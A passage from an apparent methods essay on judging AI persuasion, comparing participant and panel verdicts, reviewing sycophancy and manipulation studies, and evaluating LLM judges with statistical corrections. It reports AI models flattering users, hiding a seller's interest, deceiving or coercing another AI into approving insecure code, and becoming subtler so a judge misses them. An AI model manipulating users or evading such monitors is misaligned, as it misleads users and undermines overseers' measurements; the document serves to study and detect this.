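- the reliability of one assessor and of the whole panel, since Wong and Paritosh note that a good panel figure can hide a weak rating process
- results for each group of assessors that the study set out to compare
- how the researchers handled ties, missing ratings and "cannot decide" answers
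- ratings from before and after any discussion
- the individual ratings, with names removed, so that others can apply a different rule

For the split conversation, the entry could read: "Three of five lay assessors judged the influence unacceptable, all three because the chatbot concealed who owned it. The conversation fails under the majority rule we chose in advance, but would pass if failing required four objections."

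## When the panel and the participant disagree

The panels' verdicts still need to be compared with the judgments of the people whose minds changed. Suppose each of the 200 participants said, right after her conversation, whether the change in her view and the way it came about were acceptable. The panels rated the same conversations and decided by majority vote.

| | Panel: legitimate | Panel: not legitimate | Total |
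|---|---|---|---|
| Participant: acceptable | 124 | 36 | 160 |
| Participant: not acceptable | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The two verdicts match in 148 conversations, or 74%. Participants approve of 80% and the panel approves of 70%, so chance alone would produce 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% agreement. Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32.

The panel picks up some of what bothers participants. It failed 60% of the conversations they objected to, compared with 22.5% of the ones they approved of.

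The 52 disagreements are lopsided, since 36 go one way and 16 the other. McNemar's test checks whether an imbalance like this could be luck. It ignores the conversations where the two sides agree and calculates

(36 − 16)² / (36 + 16) ≈ 7.7.

If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a value this large would turn up about six times in a thousand. So the panel does seem stricter than the participants, by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 17). McNemar's test would give zero if the disagreements had split 26 to 26, even though the two sides would still have disagreed on about a quarter of the conversations. Kappa and McNemar's test therefore measure different things, and a study should report both, or just print the four counts.

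The imbalance also depends on how many objections the panel needs to fail a conversation. Suppose that 25 of the panel's 60 failures were three-to-two splits, and that the participant approved of 18 of those 25 conversations. If failing a conversation required four objections, all 25 would pass. There would then be 18 conversations that only the participant approved of and 23 that only the panel approved of. With the same individual judgments, the panel would be slightly more lenient than the participants instead of stricter.

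The table doesn't show who is right, because it contains two verdicts and no independent measure of legitimacy. The two groups also judged on different information, since the participants answered before they knew who sells the cameras and the assessors knew from the start. Even when the groups agree, that is weak evidence that they are right, because both may have missed the same false statistic.

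### Outsiders who underestimate pressure

There is good evidence that outsiders can miss pressure that the person in the conversation felt, and the panel may have done so in the 16 conversations that only it approved of. These cases are easy to neglect because researchers studying manipulation usually look for harm that the participant missed.

Police in the US can search someone without a warrant if that person consents voluntarily, and a judge may later have to decide whether the consent was voluntary. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) tested how well outsiders can judge this. In two laboratory experiments, 209 people were asked to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would search the phones while the owners waited in another room. Another 194 people only imagined the request and said whether a reasonable person would agree to it. Both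 groups rated how free they felt, or would feel, to refuse.

According to Criminal Legal News' *It's Time to Reconsider Consent Searches*, 100 of the 103 people (97%) who were asked to hand over their phones in the first experiment did so, but 86% of those who only imagined the request predicted that a reasonable person would refuse. In the second experiment, 90% complied, while 88% of those imagining the request predicted refusal. The people who faced the request also felt significantly less free to refuse than the others had imagined.

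In the second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told people that they had the right to say no. This did not significantly reduce compliance or make people feel freer. They conclude that people comply for social reasons, not for lack of information. If the same is true when people talk to chatbots, a line such as "you can end this conversation whenever you like" might reassure an assessor more than it helps the user.

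Part of the explanation is that someone who is calm has trouble imagining being uncomfortable. In an experiment Sommers and Bohns describe, people predicted whether they would dance on stage. They overestimated their courage when the performance was some way off, but predicted better if they had just watched a frightening film. Sommers and Bohns also cite a study in which 68% of respondents thought they would refuse to answer at least one sexually harassing question in a job interview, but nobody refused when interviewers actually asked such questions.

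Judges often infer that a suspect felt free because the officer spoke in a conversational tone and made no threats. They typically give little or no weight to defendants' testimony that they felt they had no choice. Anyone who runs a panel should worry that an assessor could reason the same way about a polite chatbot. If a user says afterwards that she felt cornered, and the transcript contains only courteous sentences, the assessor may decide that she is exaggerating.

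In these experiments, the outside view came from individuals imagining a scene rather than a panel reading a record of an actual encounter. A chatbot is also easier to refuse than a person standing in the room, so the gap may be smaller for AI persuasion. And someone can hand over a phone while privately objecting, whereas a change of opinion is harder to fake to oneself. The result isn't limited to phones, though. Sommers and Bohns also offered people a reward for accurately predicting how often motorists in Los Angeles consent to searches, and the predictions were again too low.

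This bias works against the third-person effect, which would lead assessors to overestimate the chatbot's influence. An assessor might have both biases and think the user was gullible about the error rates but free to ignore the question about the boy's parents. Researchers could test for the underestimate by asking participants how hard it was to disagree with the chatbot and asking assessors to guess their answers. They could also have half the assessors argue with the same chatbot about another topic before reading anything. If those assessors guess more accurately, as the people who had watched the frightening film did, then the others underestimated the difficulty because they had not experienced it.

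### Participants who approve of what outsiders fault

For the 36 conversations on the other side of the table, the largest body of evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues. They found that thumbs-up ratings for Claude conversations with at least a "moderate" potential for distortion were above the baseline, which came from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

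A second comparison looked at conversations in which the text showed that the distortion had actually happened. Users rated these conversations above the baseline when they had come to believe something false, but well below it when they had made value judgments or taken actions that did not fit their own values. Some users in the second group had sent romantic or family messages that the AI had written for them and soon regretted it, with one complaining, "It wasn't me."

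People's apparent ability to notice when an AI has led them to act against their values is partly a product of the method. The researchers often identified distorted actions and judgments by looking for expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. Someone who acted on such advice and felt fine about it would seldom have been counted. The finding that people don't notice when an AI has misled them about facts doesn't have this problem, because the researchers identified those cases by evidence that users had adopted the false belief.

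The outside standard was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which applied a written rubric with four levels from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because it accepts a rating of "moderate" from the model when a human chose "mild", and the analysis of the thumbs-up ratings divides the conversations between those two levels. Picking one of the four levels at random, with equal probability, would give a rating within one level of the human's at least half the time.

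The participants' side of the comparison is also weak. A thumbs-up covers the whole conversation, and people may give it because the assistant was quick or kind. It doesn't measure whether they would approve of how their view changed. So the study shows only that user ratings are a poor way to detect the things the rubric describes, not that users endorse being misled.

Experiments on flattery show the contrast more clearly, because the researchers controlled what the AI said. An AI model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, eleven AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time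 on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported that person or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows how much difference the sycophantic version made on a seven-point scale.

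| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 | Crowd consensus |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 | Crowd consensus |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 | None |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the flattering one. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

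Participants' opinions of the adviser poorly predicted its effect on them. In the second experiment, people who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but it shifted their judgment just as much. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants praised the AI as "objective" or unbiased about equally often whether it flattered or criticised them.

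The experiment in the last row of the table is the most realistic, but it is also the only one without an outside standard. Nobody else judged the participants' real conflicts, so some participants may well have been right when the AI told them they were. The researchers had also instructed the critical version to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. A person who preferred the flattering version may have been reacting to being condemned without good reason. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

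Even in the first two experiments, the forum and the participants answered different questions. The forum judged how someone had treated a friend or relative, while participants rated the quality of an AI reply. Neither judged whether the reply had influenced anyone acceptably. The forum's verdict was in practice the top comment on each post, although the researchers report that their findings about the eleven models also held with judgments from crowd workers.

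No study described here compared participants' considered verdicts with those of a human panel that had read the same persuasive conversations. The evidence suggests that both kinds of disagreement would occur, but it gives no reason to expect 36 of one and 16 of the other.

### Four explanations and how to test them

In the running example, the user approves of the conversation, but the panel fails it because the chatbot hid who sells the cameras. There are four possible explanations for this disagreement, and each predicts something researchers could observe.

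The simplest explanation is that she approved because she did not know about the seller, and would have objected if she had. To test this, researchers can tell her about the seller as neutrally as possible and ask again. If she withdraws her approval and gives the concealment as her reason, the explanation fits. Researchers should also debrief some participants whose conversations the panel passed, because a debrief can make people suspicious of anything. If 40% of participants withdraw their approval in both groups, the withdrawals are not evidence that the panel found a problem specific to the conversations it failed.

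Alternatively, she may be defending a view because it is now hers. Hall and colleagues' experiment with reversed answers suggests that a confident explanation would not rule this out. The most useful evidence would be what she thought before the conversation, so researchers could ask every participant at recruitment, among other questions, whether a chatbot may hide its owner's interests in order to persuade someone. If she said no then but now excuses the camera company, she might sincerely have changed her standard. To check, the researchers should show her another conversation, in which a chatbot hides its owner's interests while arguing for something she dislikes. If she objects to that one, she seems to be making an exception for her own case.

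The panel could also lack context that the user has. Perhaps her sister once disappeared for two days, and the question about the missing boy's parents touched on something she had thought about for years. Or she may have asked the chatbot in an earlier session to argue as hard as it could. If assessors change their verdict after learning this, they lacked context. The researchers should give them a short list of facts and leave out the user's defence of the conversation, which might persuade them. A comparison group should get an equally long list of irrelevant facts, because some people change their answers whenever they are asked twice.

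Finally, the two sides may hold different values. The user might know everything the panel knows and still think that a company may keep quiet about its interests as long as its figures are right. This explanation is more plausible when both sides have the same facts, agree about what the chatbot did, and still disagree in the same way about chatbots that argue for vaccines or lower taxes. It is the most tempting of the four explanations to assume, but it needs the most evidence because the other three have to be ruled out first.

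Suppose researchers follow up all 36 conversations with these invented results:

- In 15, the participant withdraws her approval once she has the missing facts.
- In 8, the panel reverses its verdict once it has the missing context.
- In 5, the participant excuses a tactic that she had rejected beforehand and still rejects in other conversations.
- In 8, both sides know the same things and apply their standards consistently.

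Only the last 8, or 4% of the 200 conversations, look like real disagreements about values. A careless reader of the original table would have thought that the panel's values clashed with the participants' in 18%. In practice, the four groups will overlap. A participant can lack information and also be inclined to defend herself, in which case the order of the tests decides her group.

The 16 conversations that only the participant objected to need the same treatment. The panel may have underestimated the pressure, or not known that the chatbot had brought the user back to the subject three evenings in a row. But the participant can be mistaken too. If she gives her verdict after the cameras have led to her brother's arrest, she may be blaming the conversation for bad luck, as an assessor would. Asking her before her vote has had any consequences avoids this. Misleadingly telling her that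 "the chatbot was designed to manipulate you" could also lead her to object to a fair conversation.

### The participant's authority over her own mind

None of these tests settles what to do about the remaining cases, or how much an uninformed participant's approval should count.

Unlike the panel members, the user has to live with her opinion of the cameras, vote on it and explain it to her neighbours. She also has the best access to what she cares about. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover her values for herself, and that an AI which substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering her, even if it means well. They are writing about AI assistants, but the argument also applies to a panel of five strangers. If manipulation is wrong partly because someone else takes over a decision that belongs to her, a panel that overrules her considered approval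 comes close to doing the same thing.

Outsiders may also mistake a choice for a loss of control. Anthropic notes in its summary of the Claude study that the worrying patterns mostly involve people who actively and repeatedly seek the AI's guidance on personal decisions. This can look like surrender to an assessor, but the user may feel that she has found a good adviser. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the user's perspective, using ethnographic data on 51 daily chatbot users to link how they use chatbots to the gains in agency they perceive. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Adults sometimes choose to hand over authority, and the question is how this affects their beliefs, values and actions.

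The best objection to relying on the participant's judgment is that the conversation she is judging has influenced that judgment. If a chatbot has convinced her that it can be trusted, she will approve of what it did because she trusts it. Her approval is then another effect of the influence, so citing it as evidence that the influence was fair would be circular.

This objection is right about some cases, but it can't be right about all of them. Someone who has learned statistics from a good teacher also judges the teaching from a point of view it gave her, and nobody thinks her approval is worthless. If this circularity were enough to discredit her, nobody could ever legitimately approve of their own change of mind. So researchers need evidence of some fault besides the change itself, such as a false claim or a hidden interest, before they discount a participant's verdict. They can also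 check the verdict against standards the participant stated before the conversation, which it cannot have altered. Those standards are still the participant's own, so this check leaves her authority mostly in place.

People can have good reasons to revise their standards during a conversation. A participant who thought all appeals to emotion were unfair may learn from a good one that she was wrong.

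### When an outsider may correct her

One reason to rely on outside assessors is that they can know things the participant couldn't see, such as the chatbot's instructions. When a panel points out that a kidnapping never happened, it is correcting a false belief on which her approval depended, without claiming to know her mind better than she does. Her impression of the adviser can also be wrong. In the sycophancy experiments, people found the flattering AI no less objective than the critical one.

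A participant's authority over her own mind also has limits when the belief concerns somebody else. The people in the Reddit disputes were deciding whether they had wronged a friend or a relative. If an AI persuades someone that she has nothing to apologise for, she may be satisfied with the conversation and still owe an apology. The friend has a stake in that question, and a crowd of outsiders may well judge it better than she can. This is a reason to listen to outsiders about her conclusion, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether the AI influenced her acceptably.

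But outsiders can also be wrong about someone else's experience. Judges have dismissed defendants' testimony that they felt they had no choice, and the phone experiments suggest that those judges were often mistaken. If a panel can tell a satisfied user that the chatbot manipulated her, it can also tell a distressed user that she was free all along. The panel's members may themselves favour or oppose the cameras, and nobody is assigned to correct their judgments.

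A reasonable reply is that the panel should correct the participant only where it has evidence it could show her. It can show her that the kidnapping was invented, or who sells the cameras. It has no comparable evidence that she ought to value privacy more than safety. Her own report is the main evidence of how hard it was to say no, so the panel needs strong evidence, such as a clear contradiction in the transcript, before rejecting it. The panel usually doesn't need to predict her informed view, as relatives must for patients who cannot speak, because researchers can inform her and ask.

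Some people will not accept the evidence. For example, some of the Claude users with distorted beliefs had come to see ordinary events as proof of coordinated surveillance, and such a user might treat a correction from the panel as part of the plot. Her refusal shouldn't overrule the panel, because whether her colleagues are spying on her is a question of fact. Sharma and colleagues also accept that for people in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. These exceptions are for factual error and danger, and they would be a bad model for judging someone who has calmly decided that she likes the cameras.

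The panel is better placed to judge whether the chatbot lied or hid something relevant, while the participant is better placed to judge how it felt to resist and, once she has the facts, whether her change of mind fits what she cares about. If both are informed and still disagree, a study should report both judgments, because an average would represent neither.

The choice has a visible effect on the headline figure. In the original 200 conversations, the share that "fails" is

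- 12% if both the participant and the panel must object
- 20% if only the participant's verdict counts
- 30% if only the panel's verdict counts
- 38% if an objection from either is enough

A developer looking for faults would benefit from reading all 76 conversations behind the last figure. The strongest evidence for accusing the developer of manipulating its users is in the 24 conversations behind the first figure, where the participant and the panel independently raised the same objection.

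## Language models as substitute assessors

Five assessors can manage the 200 conversations in the running example. If the company behind the chatbot wants verdicts on 10,000 conversations, the assessors would need to give 50,000 ratings. At five minutes per rating and $10 an hour, the rate *CogManip* paid its annotators, the work would take almost 4,200 hours and cost about $42,000. Researchers with this much text often use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give the rating that an assessor would otherwise give. At an assumed price of two cents per reading, running the judge twice on all 10,000 conversations would cost $400.

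Most studies that use language models as judges have more text than people could label. *CogManip* needed 15 scores for each of 13,000 dialogues, and people scored only 1,680 of them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an eBook using a search engine or chatbot that secretly favoured a random fifth of the titles. When the chatbot actively promoted those titles, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search engine. To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers needed eleven yes-or-no labels for every book description in 1,207 conversations.

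### Instructions for a judge

A judge's prompt usually contains the question, a rubric, the transcript and a required format for the answer. It may also contain a few labelled examples, as Akbulut and colleagues' did. These carry the same risk as the examples used to train human assessors.

The published prompt from *CogManip* shows how much a judge's scores can depend on its instructions. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads four rounds of conversation between an AI assistant and a simulated user. It scores each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means slight signs and 9 or 10 means the user has lost all autonomy. Before giving any scores, it has to list the strategies in each round and quote its evidence. This order is useful because a person can check a quotation much faster than a bare number.

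Other parts of the same prompt raise the scores. The judge must find as many strategies as possible, must not give zeros "lightly", and may count a single unnecessary expression of empathy as one. It also reads the assistant's private reasoning, which the user never saw and which can make an innocent remark look like a tactic. A human assessor with these instructions would probably find some manipulation in almost every conversation. The scores may still be useful for ranking chatbots, but we can't use them to work out how many of the conversations were unacceptable.

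A language model acting as a judge also needs the facts. Salvi and colleagues gave theirs the catalogue entry for every book so that it could check whether the chatbot had inflated a rating. In the facial recognition case, the judge would need the true error rates and the name of the chatbot's owner, as a human assessor would.

Researchers usually set a judge's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its answers, at or near zero. The judge then gives nearly the same answer each time it reads a transcript. Running it several times at a higher temperature can show which verdicts are unstable, but the runs don't count as independent assessors because they all come from the same model.

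Researchers should test the prompt on transcripts they did not use to write it. *The AI's Poker Face* coded 57 of its 452 voice conversations by hand, then used 38 to refine the prompt and kept the other 19 for the test. Testing the judge on the 38 would have made it look better than it was, because the prompt had already been adjusted to fit those transcripts.

### How closely judges match people

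Four studies compared a judge's labels with human ones. None of the judges rated legitimacy.

| Study | What the judge rated | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, clear cases | Eight manipulative cues | Two to five outside experts | 94.8% accuracy |
| Akbulut and colleagues, difficult cases | The same cues | Two people per reply | 57.3% accuracy |
| Salvi and colleagues | Eleven ways to promote or disparage a book | Two researchers, 75 descriptions | Kappa 0.88 |
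| *CogManip* | Total manipulation score | Two annotators per dialogue, 1,680 dialogues | Correlation 0.459 |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | Rhetorical techniques, flattery and engagement with the user's reasons | One coder, 19 transcripts | 92.1% agreement |

Akbulut and colleagues' two accuracy figures differ so much mainly because one set of cases was harder. The difficult set had no obvious negatives, so 57.3% understates the judge's accuracy on ordinary replies. People agreed with about 70% of the judge's flags in this set. But the set cannot be used to measure how many subtle cues the judge and its earlier version both miss, because it includes only replies in which the earlier version had flagged something. The figures also combine all eight cues, so the judge could have recognised false urgency well and guilt badly and still produced the same results.

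On a few of the difficult cases, experts agreed more with the judge (alpha 0.15) than with lay people. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge's ratings reflect a more stable, though conservative, idea of the cues. That may be right, but an alpha of 0.15 is close to chance, so neither the judge nor the lay people were a good substitute for the experts on those cases.

The best result comes from the book descriptions. Salvi and colleagues' judge consisted of three models from different companies, and it counted a tactic only if all three found it. Its agreement with the human consensus (kappa 0.88) was about the same as the two researchers' agreement with each other (0.87). The task also suited a model judge because the texts were short, the definitions were narrow, and there was a catalogue to check against.

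People and models both struggled with the label "understated description", which means describing a book so flatly that it sounds unappealing. This label was also the second-best predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored book, after warnings about the other books. Random labelling errors tend to weaken a measured relationship, so the link between understated descriptions and people's choices may be stronger than the study found. Another label, for untrue negative claims about a book, never occurred in the 75 test descriptions, so the kappa of 0.88 does not measure whether the judge can recognise it.

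*CogManip* reports a correlation of 0.459 between the judge's scores and the human scores, which means the judge's scores account for about 21% of the variation in the human scores. With 1,680 dialogues, even a weak correlation would have a tiny p-value, so the p-value below 10⁻⁸⁷, which the paper cites partly as strong evidence that the judge is reliable, does little to show that it is.

Some of the rest is probably human noise. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.5 and the judge's had 0.9, the highest correlation one could expect, even if both measured exactly the same thing, would be

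√(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67.

On those assumptions, the underlying correlation would be 0.459 / 0.67, or about 0.68. The judge could therefore be better than the observed correlation of 0.459 suggests. But the correlation uses rescaled scores, so it does not test whether the judge finds too much manipulation overall.

In the voice study, the judge agreed with one coder 92.1% of the time and with a second 90.1% of the time. Flattery occurred in nearly all the conversations, which inflates these percentages. Suppose the judge and a coder both find flattery in 17 of 19 transcripts, both find none in one, and disagree about the last. They agree on 94.7% of the transcripts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.64.

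### Where judges go wrong

Language model judges tend to hide disagreement between people. If 60% of assessors would object to the question about the missing boy's parents, a judge run at a low temperature may fail the transcript in all 20 runs, although 8 of 20 people would have passed it. A judge given examples with majority labels learns to predict the majority view, so it cannot estimate how many people would object. Researchers can detect this by comparing the share of runs that fail each transcript with the share of people who do. If the judge fails transcripts that divide people in almost all or almost none of its runs, its consistency is not evidence that people agree.

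Small changes in wording can also change the result. Researchers can test for this by rewording the rubric without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the items, and running the same transcripts again. If the judge flags 36% of them with one version and 27% with another, the wording has changed the result by nine percentage points, which is more than many differences between chatbots. For *CogManip*, researchers could start by removing the warning about zeros.

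A judge may be lenient towards models from its own family. *The AI's Poker Face* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge conversations with GPT-4o, partly to reduce this risk. In *CogManip*, GPT-4o judged 13 models, several of them also from OpenAI. The more capable models generally had higher manipulation scores, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was an exception. The paper suggests that safety training may be the reason. A lenient judge could also explain this exception, but not the whole ranking, since models from Anthropic and Meta also scored below the four most manipulative ones. People scored some of GPT-5.4's dialogues too, so it should be possible to check whether GPT-4o was more lenient than they were towards GPT-5.4 in particular.

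Favouritism of this kind can reverse a comparison. Suppose people would fail 30% of the conversations from each of two chatbots, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of the conversations people would pass. If the judge catches 80% of the bad conversations from an unrelated chatbot but only 60% from a related one, it will flag 34.5% of the unrelated chatbot's conversations and 28.5% of the related one's. The related chatbot will look six points better, although people would fail both equally often.

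A judge model's political leanings can have a similar effect. In *The AI's Poker Face*, GPT-4o moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, even when it had no assigned position. A judge that leans the same way might classify those conversations as neutral information and conversations that push the other way as persuasion. Mirrored transcripts are a good test for this, and they work better with a model than with human assessors because the model can rate the two versions in separate runs, with no memory of the first.

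Extra judges, like extra assessors, help only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly flag 10% of harmless texts independently, a rule that requires all three to agree will wrongly flag only 0.1%. But if the rubric leads all three to misread the same 6% of those texts, the rule will still wrongly flag at least 6%. Requiring unanimity also increases misses, because any one judge can block a correct flag. Salvi and colleagues' three models still unanimously flagged 92% of the tactics that people had found. If their misses had been independent, the models would have had to miss less than 3% each on average, so either all three were very good or they mostly missed the same tactics.

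A single judge can also make related errors in two measurements. In *CogManip*, the judge scored both how manipulative the assistant was and how well the simulated user resisted. The two scores, averaged by model and scenario type, had a correlation of −0.89. The researchers conclude that stronger manipulation has a greater effect on the user. But the judge gave both scores in the same answer, so judging the assistant to be manipulative could have led it to rate the user's resistance lower. Using a separate judge for each score, and showing the judge of resistance only the user's messages, would reduce this problem.

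The transcript itself may persuade the judge. *Inter-Agent Influence* tested something close to this by having one AI ask another to approve something that broke a written policy, such as computer code with a security flaw. The second AI had access to the policy throughout. Instructing the first AI to persuade raised the approval rate by about 19 percentage points, instructing it to deceive raised it by 31, and instructing it to coerce raised it by 6.

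Some of this increase came from letting the first AI keep arguing after a refusal, while the comparison conversations ended at the first decision. A judge of chatbot transcripts is also safer because the chatbot is not talking to it and cannot reply to its verdict. But the judge still reads the chatbot's arguments. If the chatbot tells the user that it has no commercial interest in the cameras, and nobody tells the judge who owns the chatbot, the judge may accept the claim. Researchers can test for this by adding a sentence in which the chatbot calls its own advice balanced. The sentence is not evidence of balance, so it should not make the verdict more favourable.

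### A judge can copy human mistakes

All these comparisons treat human labels as the correct answer. If assessors pass a conversation only because nobody told them who owns the chatbot, a model that also passes it will count as accurate. The same is true if the assessors' politics or low opinion of users affects their verdict. The more closely a model matches the assessors, the more of their mistakes it will repeat across thousands of transcripts.

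Validation against human assessors can count a judge's correct verdict as an error. If the judge has the fact-check and notices a false statistic that all five assessors overlooked, the validation will record a false alarm. Researchers should therefore read a sample of the disagreements before they change the prompt to remove them, ideally with a subject expert who does not know which verdict came from the model. Adjusting the prompt until the judge agrees with the assessors may teach it to ignore false statistics.

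The choice of people a judge is compared with matters for the same reason. Akbulut and colleagues' judge would have looked poor on the difficult cases if compared with lay people, and somewhat better if compared with experts.

### Correcting the judge's rate

Suppose a judge reads each of 10,000 transcripts twice and flags 36% of the readings. Human panels rate a random sample of 500 of these transcripts and fail 150 (30%). The table compares the panels' verdicts with the judge's 1,000 readings of those 500 transcripts.

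| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 transcripts that the panels failed | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| 350 transcripts that the panels passed | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 345 | 655 | 1,000 |

The judge's sensitivity, the share of human-failed transcripts that it flags, is 240 / 300 = 0.80. Its specificity, the share of human-passed transcripts that it leaves alone, is 595 / 700 = 0.85. It therefore wrongly flags 15% of the transcripts that people would pass. If p is the share of all 10,000 that people would fail, the judge should flag

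0.80p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.36,

which gives

p = (0.36 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) ≈ 32.3%.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data in a simpler way. On the 500 transcripts that people also labelled, the judge flagged 34.5% of readings and the panels failed 30% of transcripts, so the judge was 4.5 points too high on average. Subtracting this from its rate on all 10,000 gives

36% − (34.5% − 30%) = 31.5%.

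The two answers differ because the methods treat one small difference differently. The judge flagged 1.5 points more in the full set than in the labelled sample, and both corrected rates have the form

corrected rate = 30% + w × (36% − 34.5%).

Prediction-powered inference sets w to 1, so it adds the full 1.5 points. The calculation with sensitivity and specificity assumes that the judge's errors have shrunk the real difference, so it divides by 0.65, which makes w about 1.54. Setting w to 0 ignores the judge. Choosing w to minimize the random error gives about 0.58 here. The intervals below are approximate and assume that the judge's two readings of a transcript nearly always agree.

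| Method | Weight w | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | None | 36.0% | 35% to 37% |
| Human sample alone | 0 | 30.0% | 26% to 34% |
| Weight with the smallest random error | 0.58 | 30.9% | 28% to 34% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 31.5% | 28% to 35% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.54 | 32.3% | 27% to 38% |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval and is the least trustworthy, because its interval accounts for chance in which transcripts the study collected but not for the judge's mistakes. The corrected rates have much wider intervals. With prediction-powered inference, the judge's 20,000 readings improve the estimate only about as much as 100 more human-labelled transcripts would, or about 300 if the readings are given the best weight.

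At the prices assumed earlier, having five assessors read 100 transcripts would cost about $420, roughly as much as having the judge read all 10,000. A judge of this quality is therefore poor value for estimating one overall rate, unless researchers use the better weight. It is more useful for finding conversations that people should read. Human panels would fail about 72% of the conversations it flags, compared with 10% of the rest.

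Correcting the overall rate does not correct the individual verdicts. By those figures, people would pass about 1,000 of the roughly 3,600 conversations that the judge flags, and would fail about 650 of the 6,400 that it doesn't flag. A person should judge any conversation where the individual verdict has consequences.

The correction also can't remove human mistakes. Suppose a perfectly informed panel would fail 40% of the conversations, but the actual panels fail only 30% because they miss false statistics. Every method in the table would then estimate the 30% figure, and labelling more transcripts the same way would narrow the interval around 30% without correcting the error.

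### What the correction assumes

Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of conversations for people to label. If researchers ask people to label only conversations the judge has flagged, they will learn about its false alarms but not about what it misses. They can include more of the flagged conversations if they record each conversation's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. The people who label the sample should not see the judge's answers, and the sample should exclude any transcripts used to improve the judge's prompt.

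The method with sensitivity and specificity can work with a sample that contains an unusual number of bad conversations, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in the sample and in the full set. Akbulut and colleagues' results show why this assumption can fail. On their clear cases, the judge had a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938. If these figures and the 94.8% accuracy all describe one pool of labels, the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the negatives. But when a model was only helping a simulated user to decide, the judge flagged just 1.9% of its replies for any of the eight cues. Even if all those flags were wrong, the false alarm rate was less than half of what the clear cases imply.

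A change in the chatbot can be more dangerous because it can look like progress. Suppose an update makes the company's chatbot subtler but no less objectionable, so people would still fail 32.3% of its conversations. The judge now catches only 60% of those and flags about 29.5% of all conversations. If the company corrects that figure using the old sensitivity of 0.80, it gets a rate of about 22%. It would then report an improvement of ten points, although the rate only fell because the judge missed more of the conversations that people would fail.

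Something like this could have affected Salvi and colleagues' results. When they told the chatbots to conceal their persuasion, the gap in "understated description" between sponsored and other books shrank from 42 points to 8. The chatbots may have used the tactic less, or used it too subtly for the judge to detect. Fewer people chose a sponsored book in this version (40.7% instead of 61.2%), so the chatbots probably held back somewhat. Human labels from this version would show how much.

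Judges' labels can also distort a result when researchers use them to choose which transcripts to analyse. *Inter-Agent Influence* estimated the effect of coercion from runs in which graders found an attempt to coerce and no broken rules. In these runs, coercion raised approval by 15 points, whereas instructing an AI to coerce raised it by 6 points across all runs. Much of the gap arises because many of the AIs never tried to coerce anyone. But an analysis that did not discard runs in this way also found an effect smaller than 15 points, and the researchers think the selection probably exaggerated the effect.

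A new human sample is necessary whenever something changes that could affect the judge's mistakes:

- the judge model, including an update that its provider releases under the same name
- the judge's prompt, examples or supporting facts
- the chatbot or its instructions
- the topics, languages or kinds of user
- the people who label the sample, or the standard they apply

Researchers comparing chatbots need a separate human-labelled sample for each one, because a single average correction would not remove any bias toward particular chatbots. Detecting a drop in sensitivity takes a fairly large sample. If human assessors fail 30% of conversations, they have to label about 330 chosen at random to find 100 fails. Even then, an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

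Even when nothing obvious has changed, researchers can have people label a few dozen random transcripts every month and track how far their verdicts differ from the judge's. If that difference changes by more than chance would explain, researchers should stop using the old correction until they have a new full sample.
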